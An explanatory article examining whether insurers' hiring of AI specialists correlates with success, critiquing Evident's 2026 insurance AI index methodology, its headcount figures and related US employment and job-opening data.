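# AI hiring at insurance companies and its link to business success

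## The June 2026 report and the insurance terms needed to read it

AI specialists are people whose job is to build, install or manage artificial intelligence systems. Insurance companies employ them and use those systems for tasks such as reading claims documents, pricing policies and catching fraud. On 16 June 2026, the London benchmarking firm Evident published the second edition of the Evident AI Index for Insurance, its annual ranking of 30 large insurers in North America and Europe. The British technology publication Computer Weekly covered the new edition in *Insurance industry AI recruitment correlates with success*, which claimed that insurers are hiring AI specialists faster and that AI hiring correlates with success.

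"Success" in that article means a high place in Evident's ranking, not profit. The ranking measures what Evident calls AI maturity, a score that combines an insurer's AI staff and training, its research and investments, its executives' public attention to AI and its work on responsible use. The article's only evidence for a correlation is that Allianz, the German insurer in first place, employs 28% more AI specialists than AXA, the French insurer in second. Two companies are too few to establish a correlation, and the comparison is partly circular, because talent counts for 45% of the score and so having many AI specialists helps an insurer rank high. Insurance Journal's *Ranking* (2026) made the same point, calling the overlap between the leaders on talent and the leaders overall "unsurprising".

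Evident's *2026 Key Findings Report* (2026) found that AI-specialist roles "grew 32%" in a year while the wider workforce shrank by 2.2%. Computer Weekly wrote that insurers "recruited 32% more" AI experts, but Evident's figure is for headcount, the number of people in post on a date, rather than recruitment, the number who join over a period. If an insurer starts the year with 100 AI specialists, hires 40 and loses 8, its headcount grows 32%, but its recruitment may have risen or fallen, depending on how many it hired the year before.

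CIO Dive, a news site for IT executives, made a similarly unsupported claim about success. It wrote of the index that talent was "critical to success", and that talent, innovation, leadership and transparency "had the biggest effect on success". Those four are the index's pillars, the categories that Evident weights and adds up to get the score, so they affect an insurer's rank by definition. Neither article compares the ranking with any insurer's financial results.

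### Evident and its customers

Alexandra Mousavizadeh and Annabel Ayles founded Evident in 2022. The firm was incorporated on 21 June that year under its earlier name, Indexlab London Ltd, according to its entry in the UK company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for EVIDENT INSIGHTS LTD (14184948)*. Both founders came from the British news company Tortoise Media, where Mousavizadeh had built a ranking of countries by strength in AI and Ayles had run the commercial team.

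The firm first became known for ranking banks. Its first index, in January 2023, covered 23 of them and used the same four pillars that it now applies to insurers. In *JPMorgan Chase tops first-of-its-kind ranking of A.I. progress in banking*, Kahn (2023) reported that Mousavizadeh said the index could assess capabilities but not necessarily how well they paid off. "In terms of impact, the jury is out," she told him, though she thought it might later be possible to tie a particular AI strategy to commercial success. The firm published its first ranking of insurers in June 2025.

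Anyone can read the rankings, but Evident sells the detail behind them. Evident's *Membership* offers subscribers data on 50 banks and 30 insurers, a dashboard of the raw metrics and a place at its events. Members can also get a customised report comparing their score with their peers', and a separate private service compares a company's AI spending and returns with those of other institutions. Evident's *About us* counts insurers' decision-makers among the members. It also lists corporate communications leaders among the groups the firm serves and offers to help them "increase visibility of your company's AI initiatives". This offer is awkward because the index draws on press releases, corporate social media accounts and interviews with executives, so an insurer that talks more about its AI gives Evident more to score.

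Evident's *Principles of Independence* bars staff from owning shares in individual ranked companies or exchanging gifts with them. It also keeps researchers out of sales, except to explain technical points, and says that a company need not be a client to appear in an index. Evident's sales to ranked companies are not evidence that any of them has bought a higher ranking.

Evident does have a more general interest in insurers believing that their place in the ranking matters. In explaining why it exists, it warns that businesses that fall behind on AI "risk irrelevance". The top-ranked insurers have reasons to agree. Allianz announced its first place with a quotation from Mousavizadeh, who said the company was "setting the standard for AI adoption in the insurance sector", and managers from Allianz UK, Munich Re and Liberty Mutual spoke at Evident's results event on 7 July. Better evidence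 on whether AI maturity improves financial results will come from financial accounts and from outside researchers, who have less of a stake in the answer.

### Kinds of insurer and where they use AI

The 30 companies in the index fall into four types. Property and casualty (P&C) insurers, such as Progressive and Liberty Mutual in the US, cover damage to things such as houses and cars. They also cover liability, the policyholder's legal duty to pay for harm to someone else. Life insurers, such as MassMutual, pay out when a policyholder dies and commonly sell retirement income too, under contracts that can run for decades. Composite insurers, such as Allianz and AXA, sell both life and P&C insurance. Reinsurers insure other insurers, taking on part of their losses in return for a premium. By Insurance Journal's count, the index has nine P&C insurers, nine composites and ten life insurers, which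 leaves two reinsurers, Munich Re and Swiss Re.

The type of insurance a company sells affects how much data it has for AI systems. In the first edition of the index, P&C insurers scored almost a third higher than life insurers on average. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), in *Special Edition*, attribute this partly to frequent contact with customers, which gives P&C companies new data sooner. A car insurer regularly receives claims for dents and collisions, while a life insurer may receive only one claim on a policy in forty years.

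Evident collects what it calls use cases, each of them one specific application of AI in a company. Claims management makes up 28% of those that insurers have disclosed, internal operations 20%, and underwriting and pricing 17%, according to Sellers, in *Allianz leads the pack*. (Underwriting is the decision whether to accept a risk, and on what terms.) Some examples show what the categories contain:

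- **Claims.** Progressive's customers upload photographs of a damaged car, and a computer-vision model identifies the damaged parts and estimates the repair cost. The company reports that its adjusters, the staff who assess claims, now complete 2.5 times as many.
- **Underwriting and pricing.** AXA's P&C subsidiary uses a model that turns 20 variables, drawn partly from satellite images, into a wildfire risk score for a site.
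- **Fraud detection.** This often happens inside claims handling. Allianz's Nemo system processes claims for spoiled food with seven AI agents, and one part of it checks each claim for signs of fraud before another makes the payment.
- **Customer service.** Manulife, a Canadian insurer, has a tool that summarises calls and so shortens the time that call-centre staff spend on each one.

These shares reflect what insurers choose to announce as well as what they actually do. A survey by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), covered a much wider group of 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but most of those users were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Back-office tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses, and customer-facing applications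 made up 36%.

Evident's *Insurers embrace AI, but are not yet giving it the final say* (2026) reports that the 30 ranked insurers announced 37 new use cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27 in the first. Underwriting and pricing was the fastest-growing area, so the emphasis may be shifting toward it.

### Loss, expense and combined ratios

Insurers' interest in underwriting and claims has a simple financial reason, and it takes three ratios to see it.

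The **loss ratio** is claims costs divided by premiums earned. Claims costs include money the insurer has set aside for claims it has not yet paid, so the figure is partly an estimate. An insurer earns a premium gradually over the life of the policy, so six months into a one-year policy, it has earned half.

The **expense ratio** is the cost of selling and running the business, such as commissions, salaries and marketing, divided by premiums. Companies differ on which premiums they use. IRMI's insurance glossary entry *combined ratio* allows either earned premiums or written premiums. Written premiums are the full price of the policies sold in the period.

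The **combined ratio** is the loss ratio plus the expense ratio. An insurer makes an underwriting profit when it is below 100% and a loss when it is above.

An insurer that earns 100 in premiums, incurs claims of 65 and spends 28 on expenses has a loss ratio of 65%, an expense ratio of 28% and a combined ratio of 93%, which leaves an underwriting profit of 7. The table shows what happens to that insurer if one thing changes by 2% and everything else stays the same.

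| Change | Premiums | Claims | Expenses | Combined ratio | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 65 | 28 | 93.00% | – |
| Claims fall 2% | 100 | 63.70 | 28 | 91.70% | 1.30 |
| Expenses fall 2% | 100 | 65 | 27.44 | 92.44% | 0.56 |
| Prices rise 2% | 102 | 65 | 28 | 91.18% | 1.82 |

In this example, a 2% saving on claims is worth 1.3 points, compared with 0.56 for a 2% saving on expenses. The claims saving raises the underwriting profit from 7 points to 8.3, an increase of nearly a fifth. The insurer would have to cut expenses by about 4.6% to get the same result. Claims typically take 60% to 80% of premium income, according to figures Sellers reports from the index, so a 2% saving on them is usually worth between 1.2 and 1.6 points. This explains the appeal of AI that selects risks better, prices them more accurately or stops overpayments.

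The arithmetic shows how much a saving is worth, but not how hard it is to achieve. Insurers owe most claims money under contract, and the amount depends on storms, repair bills and court awards, which no model controls. Saving staff time is easier to do and measure, which may be why insurers report it most often. Among 65 disclosed use cases with a stated outcome, 75% showed productivity gains and 2% showed higher revenue.

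Accounting also affects where a gain appears. Verisk's *Insurance fundamentals*, an explainer from a data company that serves the industry, counts the cost of investigating and settling claims, including adjusters' salaries, in the loss ratio. By that definition, a tool that lets adjusters work faster improves the loss ratio even if the insurer pays claimants the same amounts as before. Other staff salaries count as expenses, so an insurer that hires AI specialists for its technology department would raise its expense ratio at once, while any benefit in claims would come later and appear in the loss ratio. In 2025, Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote for Evident that insurers that "lean into AI" had pushed their expense ratios down. Even if they are right, expenses are the smaller of the two costs.

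As the last row of the table shows, an insurer that raises prices by 2% and keeps the same customers and costs improves its combined ratio by more than either saving would, without any AI. Weather can change the ratio even more. Verisk's *U.S. P&C insurers post strong underwriting gains through first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the ratio for American P&C insurers as a group improved from 96.5 in the first half of 2025 to 92.7 in the first half of 2026. That 3.8-point improvement is nearly three times the effect of the 2% claims saving in the example. The trade association that helped to compile the figures credits the better profits largely to lower catastrophe losses, after the Los Angeles wildfires had hurt the 2025 results. A one-point gain from AI could easily go unnoticed in a change of that size.

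Some insurers remove part of this noise by also publishing a combined ratio that excludes catastrophes and revisions to earlier years' claims. Chubb (2026) reported a P&C combined ratio of 83.8% for the second quarter, and 82.2% with those excluded. Comparing the adjusted ratio over several years and against similar companies gives about the best public evidence of whether an insurer has become better at choosing and handling risks.

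Net profit is a less precise measure because it includes what insurers earn by investing the premiums they hold, so an insurer with a combined ratio above 100% can still make money overall. In the first half of 2026, American P&C insurers made $59.6 billion from investments and $31.7 billion from underwriting. A good year for net profit may therefore have little to do with claims or pricing.

The combined ratio is of little use for life insurance, because a premium paid this year may belong to a claim due decades from now. Chubb reported the result of its life business as income, $332 million for the quarter. Ten of the 30 insurers are life insurers and nine are composites, so any test of the whole ranking has to use broader measures, such as profit or return on equity. Those measures include investment results, which claims and pricing models did not affect.

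## Counting AI specialists at 30 large insurers

There is no standard definition of an AI job, so two insurers with identical staff could report very different numbers of AI specialists. Evident therefore counts the specialists itself, from outside the companies. Its results are estimates that depend on where it looks for people and which job titles it accepts.

### How Evident counts

Evident gathers its data with language models and its own machine-learning tools. According to the method note in its full 2026 report, quoted by Insurance Journal, the data come from companies' public disclosures, such as press releases and investor materials, and from "a range of third-party data platforms". Press releases don't list every data scientist at a company, so the headcounts probably come mostly from the platforms, which the note does not name. Invezz's *Is insurance AI just a cost-cutter?*, an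 article on the 2025 edition, includes LinkedIn profiles among the sources. The trade journal Carrier Management emailed Evident to ask what data it had used to count AI employees and their roles, but Evident did not respond.

Evident has described its method more fully for banks than for insurers. Its first bank index, in January 2023, used the LinkedIn pages of 120,000 employees who held any of 39 job titles, according to *AI & Banking Progress Report*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By June, when Evident (2023) published *The Evident AI Talent Report*, it was using more than 240 titles, sorted into six role families.

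| Role family | Some of the job titles in it |
|---|---|
| AI development | Data scientist, machine learning engineer, AI researcher |
| Data engineering | Data engineer, data architect, database administrator |
| Governance and ethics | AI ethicist, data governance, AI operational risk |
| Model risk | Model validation, model governance |
| Quant | Quantitative analyst, quantitative developer |
| Implementation | Software developer, systems engineer, AI product manager |

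In outline, Evident matched employees' job titles against its list. It counted data scientists and data engineers automatically, but counted software developers and others with implementation titles only if their online profiles contained a term such as "AI" or "ML". Evident then added up the people in the families it had chosen and divided by the company's total staff to get the company's AI talent density.

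The count depends heavily on which job families are included. At 60 banks and payment companies, Evident found about 46,000 people in AI development, data engineering, and governance and ethics. Adding the other three families brought the total to about 100,000.

Evident seems to use similar job families for insurers. It scores AI development and implementation staff under its insurance index's Talent pillar, and responsible AI staff under Transparency. In 2025, Mousavizadeh and Ayles also wrote about AI product managers, who help move AI tools from development into use. The index's public methodology pages do not list the job titles in each family or specify whether software developers at insurers need an AI term in their profiles to be counted.

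Job titles are an imperfect guide to what people do. In an example from interface's *Technical Tiers in AI Talent*, a software engineer spends 80% of her time building machine learning systems while a colleague with the same title does only conventional programming. JPMorgan Chase told investors it had 600 machine learning engineers, but Evident found that only some of them appeared to have that title. Every bank had data scientists, so they were easier to find, but some built complex models while others did simpler analysis, often in Excel.

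Researchers also disagree about which jobs to include. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines "AI development jobs" as work that contributes directly to building AI systems and requires AI expertise. This definition includes a project manager on a technical AI team but excludes a cloud database administrator. Evident's list for banks put database administrators in data engineering, which was part of its core count.

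A count that misses the same share of people each year can still give an accurate growth rate. If Evident misses a fifth of AI specialists every year, 32% growth among the people it finds is also 32% growth overall. The growth rate becomes inaccurate when job titles, profiles or Evident's own rules change between counts.

### Results for 2026

According to Evident (2026), AI specialists make up just under 2% of employees at the 30 insurers. Their number grew 32% over the preceding year, while the wider workforce shrank 2.2%.

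The growth rate is for the whole group, so the insurers with the most AI staff influence it most. In the 2025 edition, Evident counted more than 23,000 AI specialists, 59% of them at ten insurers, according to Risk & Insurance's *AXA, Allianz Dominate AI Maturity Rankings as Industry Transformation Accelerates* (2025). If those ten had increased their AI staff by 50% and the other 20 by only 6%, the total would have risen by 32%. A typical insurer's AI staff may therefore have grown much more slowly than the group's total.

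The mix of jobs changed too. Evident reports growth in AI development and AI software implementation. It interprets this as a shift from building large data pipelines, the systems that collect and prepare data, to fitting AI into particular parts of the business. CIO Dive wrote that data engineering roles "are shrinking". AI-Radar's *The Strategic Shift of AI in the Insurance Sector* made the weaker claim that their share of the AI workforce had declined. When the whole group grows 32%, any job family that grows more slowly loses share. For example, if an insurer went from 40 data engineers among 100 AI specialists to 44 among 132 a year later, their share would fall from 40% to 33% even though their number rose.

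At banks, all these families grew at once, with AI software implementation up 42%, data engineering up 14% and AI development up 6%, according to Evident figures reported in HRreview's *AI roles ‘may be the only safe jobs in banking right now’*.

Insurance managers have described a similar change in what they need. At Evident's roundtable in July, the speakers agreed that the main gap was getting staff to adopt AI rather than building it. They also identified a missing role, a "business translator" who connects the technical and business sides. Evident's count could miss people who do this job, because their titles might not appear on any list of AI roles.

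Growth in AI development came mainly from composites and reinsurers. Evident attributes this to the range of businesses, countries and risks they cover, which requires more complex risk models. P&C and life insurers had "greater depth" in software implementation, which Evident links to their focus on quick improvements in daily operations. These two findings are not directly comparable, because the first measures growth over the year and the second measures current staffing. A P&C insurer could have many implementation staff and a small but fast-growing AI development team.

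A few companies could also account for the difference. The index has only two reinsurers, and Allianz and AXA, both composites, together employ 20% of all the AI development staff, according to Insurance Edge (2026). These companies' decisions may reflect their own strategies more than the type of insurance they sell.

In the 2025 edition, AI specialists made up 2.09% of staff at American insurers, compared with 1.85% across all 30, Risk & Insurance reported. European insurers employed 36% of the AI specialists but 47% of those working on data ethics, governance and risk. Some of the American lead could come from the data, because people in some countries use online job platforms more than in others, as Evident warned in its bank report. An insurer whose staff rarely post profiles will seem to have fewer AI specialists than it has.

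### Internships, graduate jobs and AI chiefs

Evident also checks whether each insurer advertises entry-level AI jobs. It found that 25 of the 30 now advertise AI internships, up from 16 a year earlier, and 19 advertise graduate jobs in AI or data science, up from 13. These figures show that more insurers are recruiting for entry-level jobs, but not how many people they hire, because an insurer that advertises one internship counts the same as one that advertises a hundred.

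Training is even more common, with AI-specific programmes at 26 insurers. Their quality probably varies, as Evident considered only ten insurers' programmes sophisticated in 2025, meaning that they had a continuing curriculum and specialised courses. CIO Dive wrote that insurers favoured external hiring over internal development. In its own summary, Evident wrote only that insurers were turning their attention to recruiting from outside now that training was widespread.

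Insurance Journal reported that 11 of the 30 insurers had a chief AI officer or an equivalent senior post, and that two-thirds of the people in these posts, about seven, had been in the job for less than a year. Some of them may have replaced an earlier AI chief, so the number of insurers with such a post may have risen by less than that.

### How headcount can grow without more hiring

In its bank report, Evident named hiring, internal moves and departures as the three things that determine the size of an AI workforce. Changes of job title also matter. Suppose an insurer starts the year with 100 AI specialists, of whom 10 leave. It hires 20 people from outside, moves 12 across from other departments and gives 10 existing employees AI titles. Its AI workforce has grown 32% to 132, but it has recruited only 20 people from outside.

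Companies can fill many AI jobs with existing staff. Evident found that about 40% of Bank of America's core AI and data staff had come from other jobs in the bank, mostly into data engineering. Moving these people involves no recruiting, but it may be a good way for the bank to build an AI team, since they already know its systems.

Relabelling is harder to measure. Evident noticed in 2023 that some bank employees were "re-classifying themselves as AI-related talent". Because AI specialists are a small share of the workforce, even a little relabelling has a large effect on the count. The 2025 figures imply that the 30 insurers have about 1.24 million employees. If one in a thousand entered the count by adding AI to their profile, the count would rise by about 1,240, or over 5%.

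The risk is greatest in implementation jobs, if Evident uses the same rule for insurers as it did for banks. A software developer who starts to use AI tools and mentions "AI" in a profile would count as an AI specialist, even if the job is otherwise unchanged. Implementation jobs also had the most vacancies at banks, making up about 70% of the AI-related job advertisements that Evident tracked in early 2023.

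Another LinkedIn-based count, by the property firm CBRE, has grown even faster. It put the number of AI-skilled workers in the US and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026, up 45% in a year. The State of AI (2026) traced that number to information that LinkedIn members volunteer about themselves. CBRE covers every industry, so its growth rate is not directly comparable with Evident's, but relabelling could inflate both. CSET warns that measures based on AI skills are sensitive to hype and can mix people who build AI systems with people who only use them.

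Contractors also complicate the count. IT consulting firms were banks' largest source of AI staff outside their own industry and universities, and Evident noted that some of these recruits may already have been working for the bank that hired them. When a company puts such a contractor on its own payroll, it has made a real hire and its AI headcount rises by one, but the person may go on doing the same work.

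Acquisitions also add staff. In its 2023 bank figures, Evident did not add Credit Suisse's employees to those of UBS, or First Republic's to those of JPMorgan Chase, after the acquisitions. Its public methodology for insurers does not mention acquisitions.

Relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Based on the 2025 total, 32% growth means about 7,400 more AI specialists, or 0.6% of all employees at the 30 insurers. It would be surprising if all of them were existing employees who had changed their titles or profiles, when more of the insurers were advertising AI jobs. Still, relabelling and internal moves could plausibly account for a good part of the growth.

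### The 2025 and 2026 figures do not match

AI talent density rises when insurers add AI specialists, but also when they cut other staff, for example by closing a call centre. On Evident's figures, the number of specialists rose by 32% and the total workforce fell by 2.2%, so density should have risen by about 35%. About three percentage points of that rise come from the shrinking workforce.

The published densities show a much smaller rise. The 2025 edition put density at 1.85%, and the 2026 figure is "almost one in 50". An increase of 35% would have taken it to 2.5%, or one employee in 40. The table converts these densities into numbers of people, treating 23,000 as the exact total for 2025 and rounding the 2026 density up to 2%.

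| | 2025 edition | 2026, if specialists grew 32% | 2026, if specialists are 2% of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1.24 million | 1.22 million | 1.22 million |
| AI specialists | 23,000 | 30,400 | 24,300 |
| AI talent density | 1.85% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Growth in AI specialists | – | 32% | 6% |

The two results for 2026 differ by about 6,000 people, too many for rounding to explain. Density comes to about 2.5% whether the 2.2% fall in the "broader workforce" includes AI specialists or only everyone else. Evident didn't change the list of companies either, because its 2026 ranking shows how far each insurer has moved since last year, and the previous positions run from 1 to 30 with none missing.

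Evident may have narrowed its definition of an AI specialist and recounted 2025 using the new definition. If density rose 35% to reach 2%, it was about 1.48% in 2025. That would mean about 18,400 specialists that year, a fifth fewer than Evident announced at the time.

Some signs suggest that the method changed. The index had 76 indicators in 2025 and 68 in 2026. Evident also describes the second edition's method differently on two web pages. One lists "60+" indicators, while the other lists "70+" and includes a category called "AI Controls Talent" that is missing from the first. Sellers (2026) wrote in *Allianz claims top spot as gap between insurers opens up* that the new edition has two years of comparable data, as it would if Evident had recounted. These signs are only weak evidence, because a change in the number of indicators need not affect who counts as an AI specialist, and one of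 the web pages may just be out of date.

The two editions may instead use different kinds of average. If one insurer has 50 AI specialists among 1,000 employees and another has 90 among 9,000, their densities are 5% and 1%, and the simple average is 3%. Together they have 140 specialists among 10,000 employees, or 1.4%. If the 1.85% was a simple average of the 30 insurers and "one in 50" is the share of their combined workforce, the figures are not comparable, and density could still have risen by 35%.

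This explanation implies that the 30 insurers had about 1.55 million employees in 2025, compared with 1.24 million if the 1.85% was a share of all staff. Adding up the staff numbers in the companies' annual reports would show which total is closer, provided Evident counts employees the same way the companies do.

Neither Evident's public findings and methodology pages nor the trade press articles about the full report mention a changed definition or a different average. Readers cannot reproduce the 32% growth rate from the published figures. If the 2025 total and the 2026 share are both right and use the same definition, the number of AI specialists grew by only about 6%. AI staff grew while total staff fell under either growth rate, so that finding is more certain than the size of the increase.

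### Whether recruitment is accelerating

Computer Weekly reported that insurers "have accelerated recruitment" of AI professionals, but the 32% growth rate, even if it is right, covers only one year and can't show whether growth sped up. If the number of AI specialists grew 40% in the previous year, then 32% is a slowdown. Evident has published only two editions of its insurance index, which give one growth rate. When Mousavizadeh and Ayles presented the first edition, they gave no growth rate for the year before it.

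Evident has a longer series for banks. Banking Dive reported that AI roles there rose from just over 60,000 in September 2023 to nearly 80,000, and that the latest six-month increase, almost 13%, was the largest in two years. This is evidence that growth in banks' AI headcount accelerated. However, six-month growth can depend on the time of year, because investment banks have a burst of turnover around the end of the calendar year, when they pay bonuses and set new budgets, as Evident noted in 2023.

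Evident could try to estimate earlier growth at insurers from the start dates on people's profiles. It used such dates in its 2023 bank report and found that about 40% of core AI and data staff had started in their roles since January 2022. But as Evident pointed out, the data leave out everyone who has since left, which makes recent hiring look larger than it was. Suppose a company hires 100 AI specialists at the end of every year, and a fifth of those remaining from each intake leave during each following year. Just after the latest intake, its staff would include 100 specialists hired that year, 80 hired one year earlier, 64 hired two years earlier and 51 hired three years earlier. A chart of their start dates would show hiring nearly doubling in three years, even though the company hired the same number each year.

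The best sign of increased recruitment in Evident's data is that more insurers now advertise AI internships and graduate jobs. But this increase covers only one year, and advertisements do not always lead to hires. CSET notes that employers post some vacancies they do not mean to fill.

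## What payroll figures, job advertisements and hiring surveys show

Official US employment figures show whether the insurance industry's total workforce is shrinking, as Evident found at the 30 insurers it studied. They don't separate AI specialists from other staff, so they can't be used to check Evident's 32% figure directly. Job advertisements and employer surveys add some evidence about the kinds of people insurers want to hire.

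### Thirteen months of falling payrolls

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month to estimate how many people each industry has on its payrolls. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reported in early December that insurers had shed jobs for a 13th month in a row.

The Bureau's own series fits that count. Insurance employment last rose in October 2025, to 3,007,500, according to *All Employees, Insurance Carriers and Related Activities* (2026), from the data service FRED. A year later it had fallen by about 90,000 jobs, or 3%, to 2,917,800, according to the preliminary figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Carriers and Related Activities*.

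The length of the run is less certain than the size of the fall. The rise in October 2025 was only 1,100 jobs, and the Bureau revises its estimates as more employers reply. For example, it revised the loss in August 2026 from 6,300 jobs to 5,300. It also makes a larger correction once a year, and the one in early 2026 cut its estimate of job growth across the whole economy in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Insurance Business (2026) noted in *US insurers account for half of financial sector's 22,000 January job losses*. A revision could easily lengthen the run or break it, but only an enormous one could turn a loss of 90,000 jobs into a gain.

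The losses have also sped up. Insurers and related businesses lost an average of 8,200 jobs a month in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1,900 a month in 2025, according to *Insurance industry losing jobs four times faster than last year* (2026), from the health-insurance news site Becker's. By July the industry had lost about 90,000 jobs in the 17 months since its peak in February 2025, slightly more than the 87,000 it lost over 33 months between 2008 and 2011.

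Besides insurance companies, these figures cover the agencies and brokerages that sell policies and the firms that handle claims or paperwork for insurers. Agencies, brokerages and related services employed about 1.38 million people in early 2026, according to YCharts' *US Financial Activities, Insurance Agencies, Brokerages, and Related Services Employees*. That is nearly half the total. Reported job cuts at "insurers" may therefore partly reflect local agencies not replacing salespeople who retire.

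The Jacobson Group's *September 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an insurance recruitment firm, breaks the Bureau's figures down by type of business.

| Type of business | Change in US jobs, July 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reinsurance | +3.6% |
| Title insurance (covers defects in the ownership of property) | +0.3% |
| Agents and brokers | −1.1% |
| Property and casualty insurance | −1.7% |
| Third-party administrators | −2.0% |
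| Life and health insurance | −4.0% |
| Claims adjusting | −20.9% |

Some of the 20.9% fall in claims adjusting may be due to a drop in disaster work rather than to AI. The category covers firms whose main business is assessing claims for others, so an adjuster employed by Progressive counts under property and casualty insurance instead. Independent adjusting firms get much of their work from disasters, and catastrophe losses were lower in the first half of 2026 than a year before.

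Insurers themselves cut staff at a rate close to Evident's 2.2%. The similarity is partly luck, because the Bureau counts only jobs in the US, while Evident's 30 companies include European groups with staff in many countries. If an insurer moves 100 jobs from Ohio to India, American payrolls fall by 100 but the company's total stays the same. Still, both counts show that the workforce shrank, which makes that half of Evident's finding fairly secure.

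### Explanations for the job losses

Employers are citing AI more often as a reason for job cuts. American companies attributed nearly 21,000 cuts to AI in November, the most since May, and layoffs rose in insurance, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). *Tech and Finance Sectors Losing 28,000 Jobs Monthly Show AI Impact* (Boesler and Prakash, Bloomberg, 2026) also describes AI as starting to affect US employment, but treats the question of whether mass cuts will follow as unsettled. However, a company's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence, because investors would probably rather hear that it has automated the work than that it hired too many people.

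Robert Hartwig, a finance professor at the University of South Carolina, doubts that AI explains the whole decline. In *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story*, Sellers (2026) reported his comparison with 1999, when insurers began selling online and pundits predicted the end of the insurance agent. The US still had about 459,000 insurance sales agents in 2025. Hartwig expects routine jobs to keep shrinking while people who can make difficult judgements stay in demand. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because current AI systems can do a much wider range of office work than a sales website, which could take over only part of an agent's job.

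Comparing insurance with the rest of finance gives better grounds for doubting that AI is the main cause of the job losses. Finance and insurance together lost about 82,000 jobs between August 2025 and August 2026, according to the figures Sellers took from the Bureau. Insurance lost about 75,000 of them, according to The Jacobson Group, although it has only 44% of the sector's jobs. Banks, investment firms and the rest of finance lost about 7,000, or 0.2% of their staff. Banks have also been adding AI specialists quickly, so if AI were the main cause, they should have shrunk more than this. AI could still be the main cause if insurance has more routine paperwork to automate, or if growth at investment firms is hiding cuts at banks. But the gap is large enough to suggest that something specific to insurance also contributed.

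Earlier growth is one possible explanation for the job losses. Agencies, brokerages and related services grew from 1.27 million employees at the end of 2021 to 1.40 million in early 2025, an increase of about 10%. By early 2026 they had lost only about a seventh of those added jobs, according to YCharts. Some companies may have hired more people than they turned out to need, and insurers that plan cuts list overstaffing among their reasons.

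In a February webinar reported by Insurance Journal (2026), Jeff Blair of The Jacobson Group attributed a rise in involuntary departures in 2025 partly to technology and partly to mergers and acquisitions, which often leave two people doing one job. At the same webinar, Jeff Rieder of Aon, an insurance broker and consultancy, estimated that about half of the involuntary departures came from "performance management", meaning that employers had dismissed staff whose work they considered poor.

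Rieder also suggested that insurers might be pausing their hiring until they see what AI can do. If he is right, AI can reduce employment before it takes over any work, even at companies whose AI projects have so far achieved little. This is hard to check from outside, since a vacancy left open to wait for AI looks the same as one left open to save money.

A shortage of business is a less likely explanation. The industry's output grew 3.9% in 2025 and its output per hour grew 3.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An industry can cut hours while it grows only if output per hour rises faster than output, which did not happen in 2025. Most of the job losses came in 2026, for which there are no productivity figures yet. Even if those figures show a jump, AI won't necessarily be the reason, since output per hour rose 5.0% in 2022, when generative AI had hardly reached insurers.

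### Job openings more than doubled, but from a very low point

While payrolls fell, vacancies seemed to rise sharply. Sellers (2026), in *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff*, reported that openings in October had more than doubled in a year, the steepest rise of any industry, while hiring "barely moved". The 443,000 openings cover all of finance and insurance, including banks and investment firms, not insurance alone as the headline suggests. They also cover every occupation, from bank teller to machine learning engineer.

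The monthly figures swing so much that the doubling means little. The table combines several reports of the Bureau's series. Two of its monthly figures are calculated from the reported changes in openings, which rose by 9,800 in March and by 162,000 in October.

| Period | Openings in finance and insurance |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 281,000 |
| December 2025 | 138,000 |
| February 2026 | 418,000 |
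| March 2026 | 428,000 |
| September 2026 | 281,000 |
| October 2026 | 443,000 |

October's total was 58% above the 2025 average (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). March's total was nearly as high as October's (The Jacobson Group, 2026, *May 2026*), but September's only equalled the average.

People also misread the same swings in the other direction. Insurance Journal reported that in February Rieder presented December 2025, the month with the fewest openings in a decade, as a possible sign of "how AI is starting to influence" insurers' thinking about hiring. Openings had tripled by the time he spoke or soon after. AI did not become less capable that winter, so it is unlikely to explain much of either the drop or the rebound.

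Irwin found it intriguing that October's new openings were largely in white-collar fields that seem vulnerable to AI. The openings are some evidence that employers in those fields are still looking for people, but not that they are looking for AI specialists.

Openings can also double without any extra hiring, because the Bureau counts the jobs that are open at the end of each month. Suppose a company advertises ten jobs a month and fills each one after a month. It has ten openings at any time. If it starts taking two months to fill each job, it will have twenty openings, though it still hires ten people a month. A shortage of good candidates could cause such a delay, but insurers did not report one in a July survey, in which 18% said hiring had become harder over the year and 17% said it had become easier.

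### Junior jobs and PwC's barometer

Unlike payrolls and official figures on job openings, job advertisements describe the work. Researchers commonly identify AI jobs by searching the text for skills such as machine learning or for the names of AI tools, so the count depends on their list of terms. If the list includes the word "AI" on its own, an advertisement for a claims handler who can use an AI assistant counts the same as one for the engineer who builds it. Changes in wording can inflate the count, as they can with job titles. Advertisements also miss many of the people who move into AI jobs from other departments.

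In its 2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer, published on 15 June, the consulting firm PwC distinguishes "professionalised" roles, in which AI makes human expertise more valuable, from "democratised" ones, in which AI lowers the expertise a worker needs. *PwC's AI barometer says insurance is professionalising* (Sellers, 2026) reports that professionalised roles are growing twice as fast as democratised ones. PwC also found rising wages at companies more exposed to AI.

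PwC's result concerns people whose work AI changes, a much larger group than AI specialists. An underwriter who lets software handle simple applications and spends the day on complicated ones has a professionalised role, but does not build or manage AI. The result could hold throughout the insurance industry even if no insurer had hired a data scientist.

Sellers argued that the finding "maps precisely" onto American insurance. He said that demand is growing for senior underwriters, analysts, compliance staff and technologists, and shrinking in data entry, call centres and standard claims processing. He may well be right, but he supported this with the fall in openings to 138,000 in December 2025. That figure covers all of finance and insurance, so it can't show which roles are growing. It was also out of date by June, because openings had recovered to 428,000 in March.

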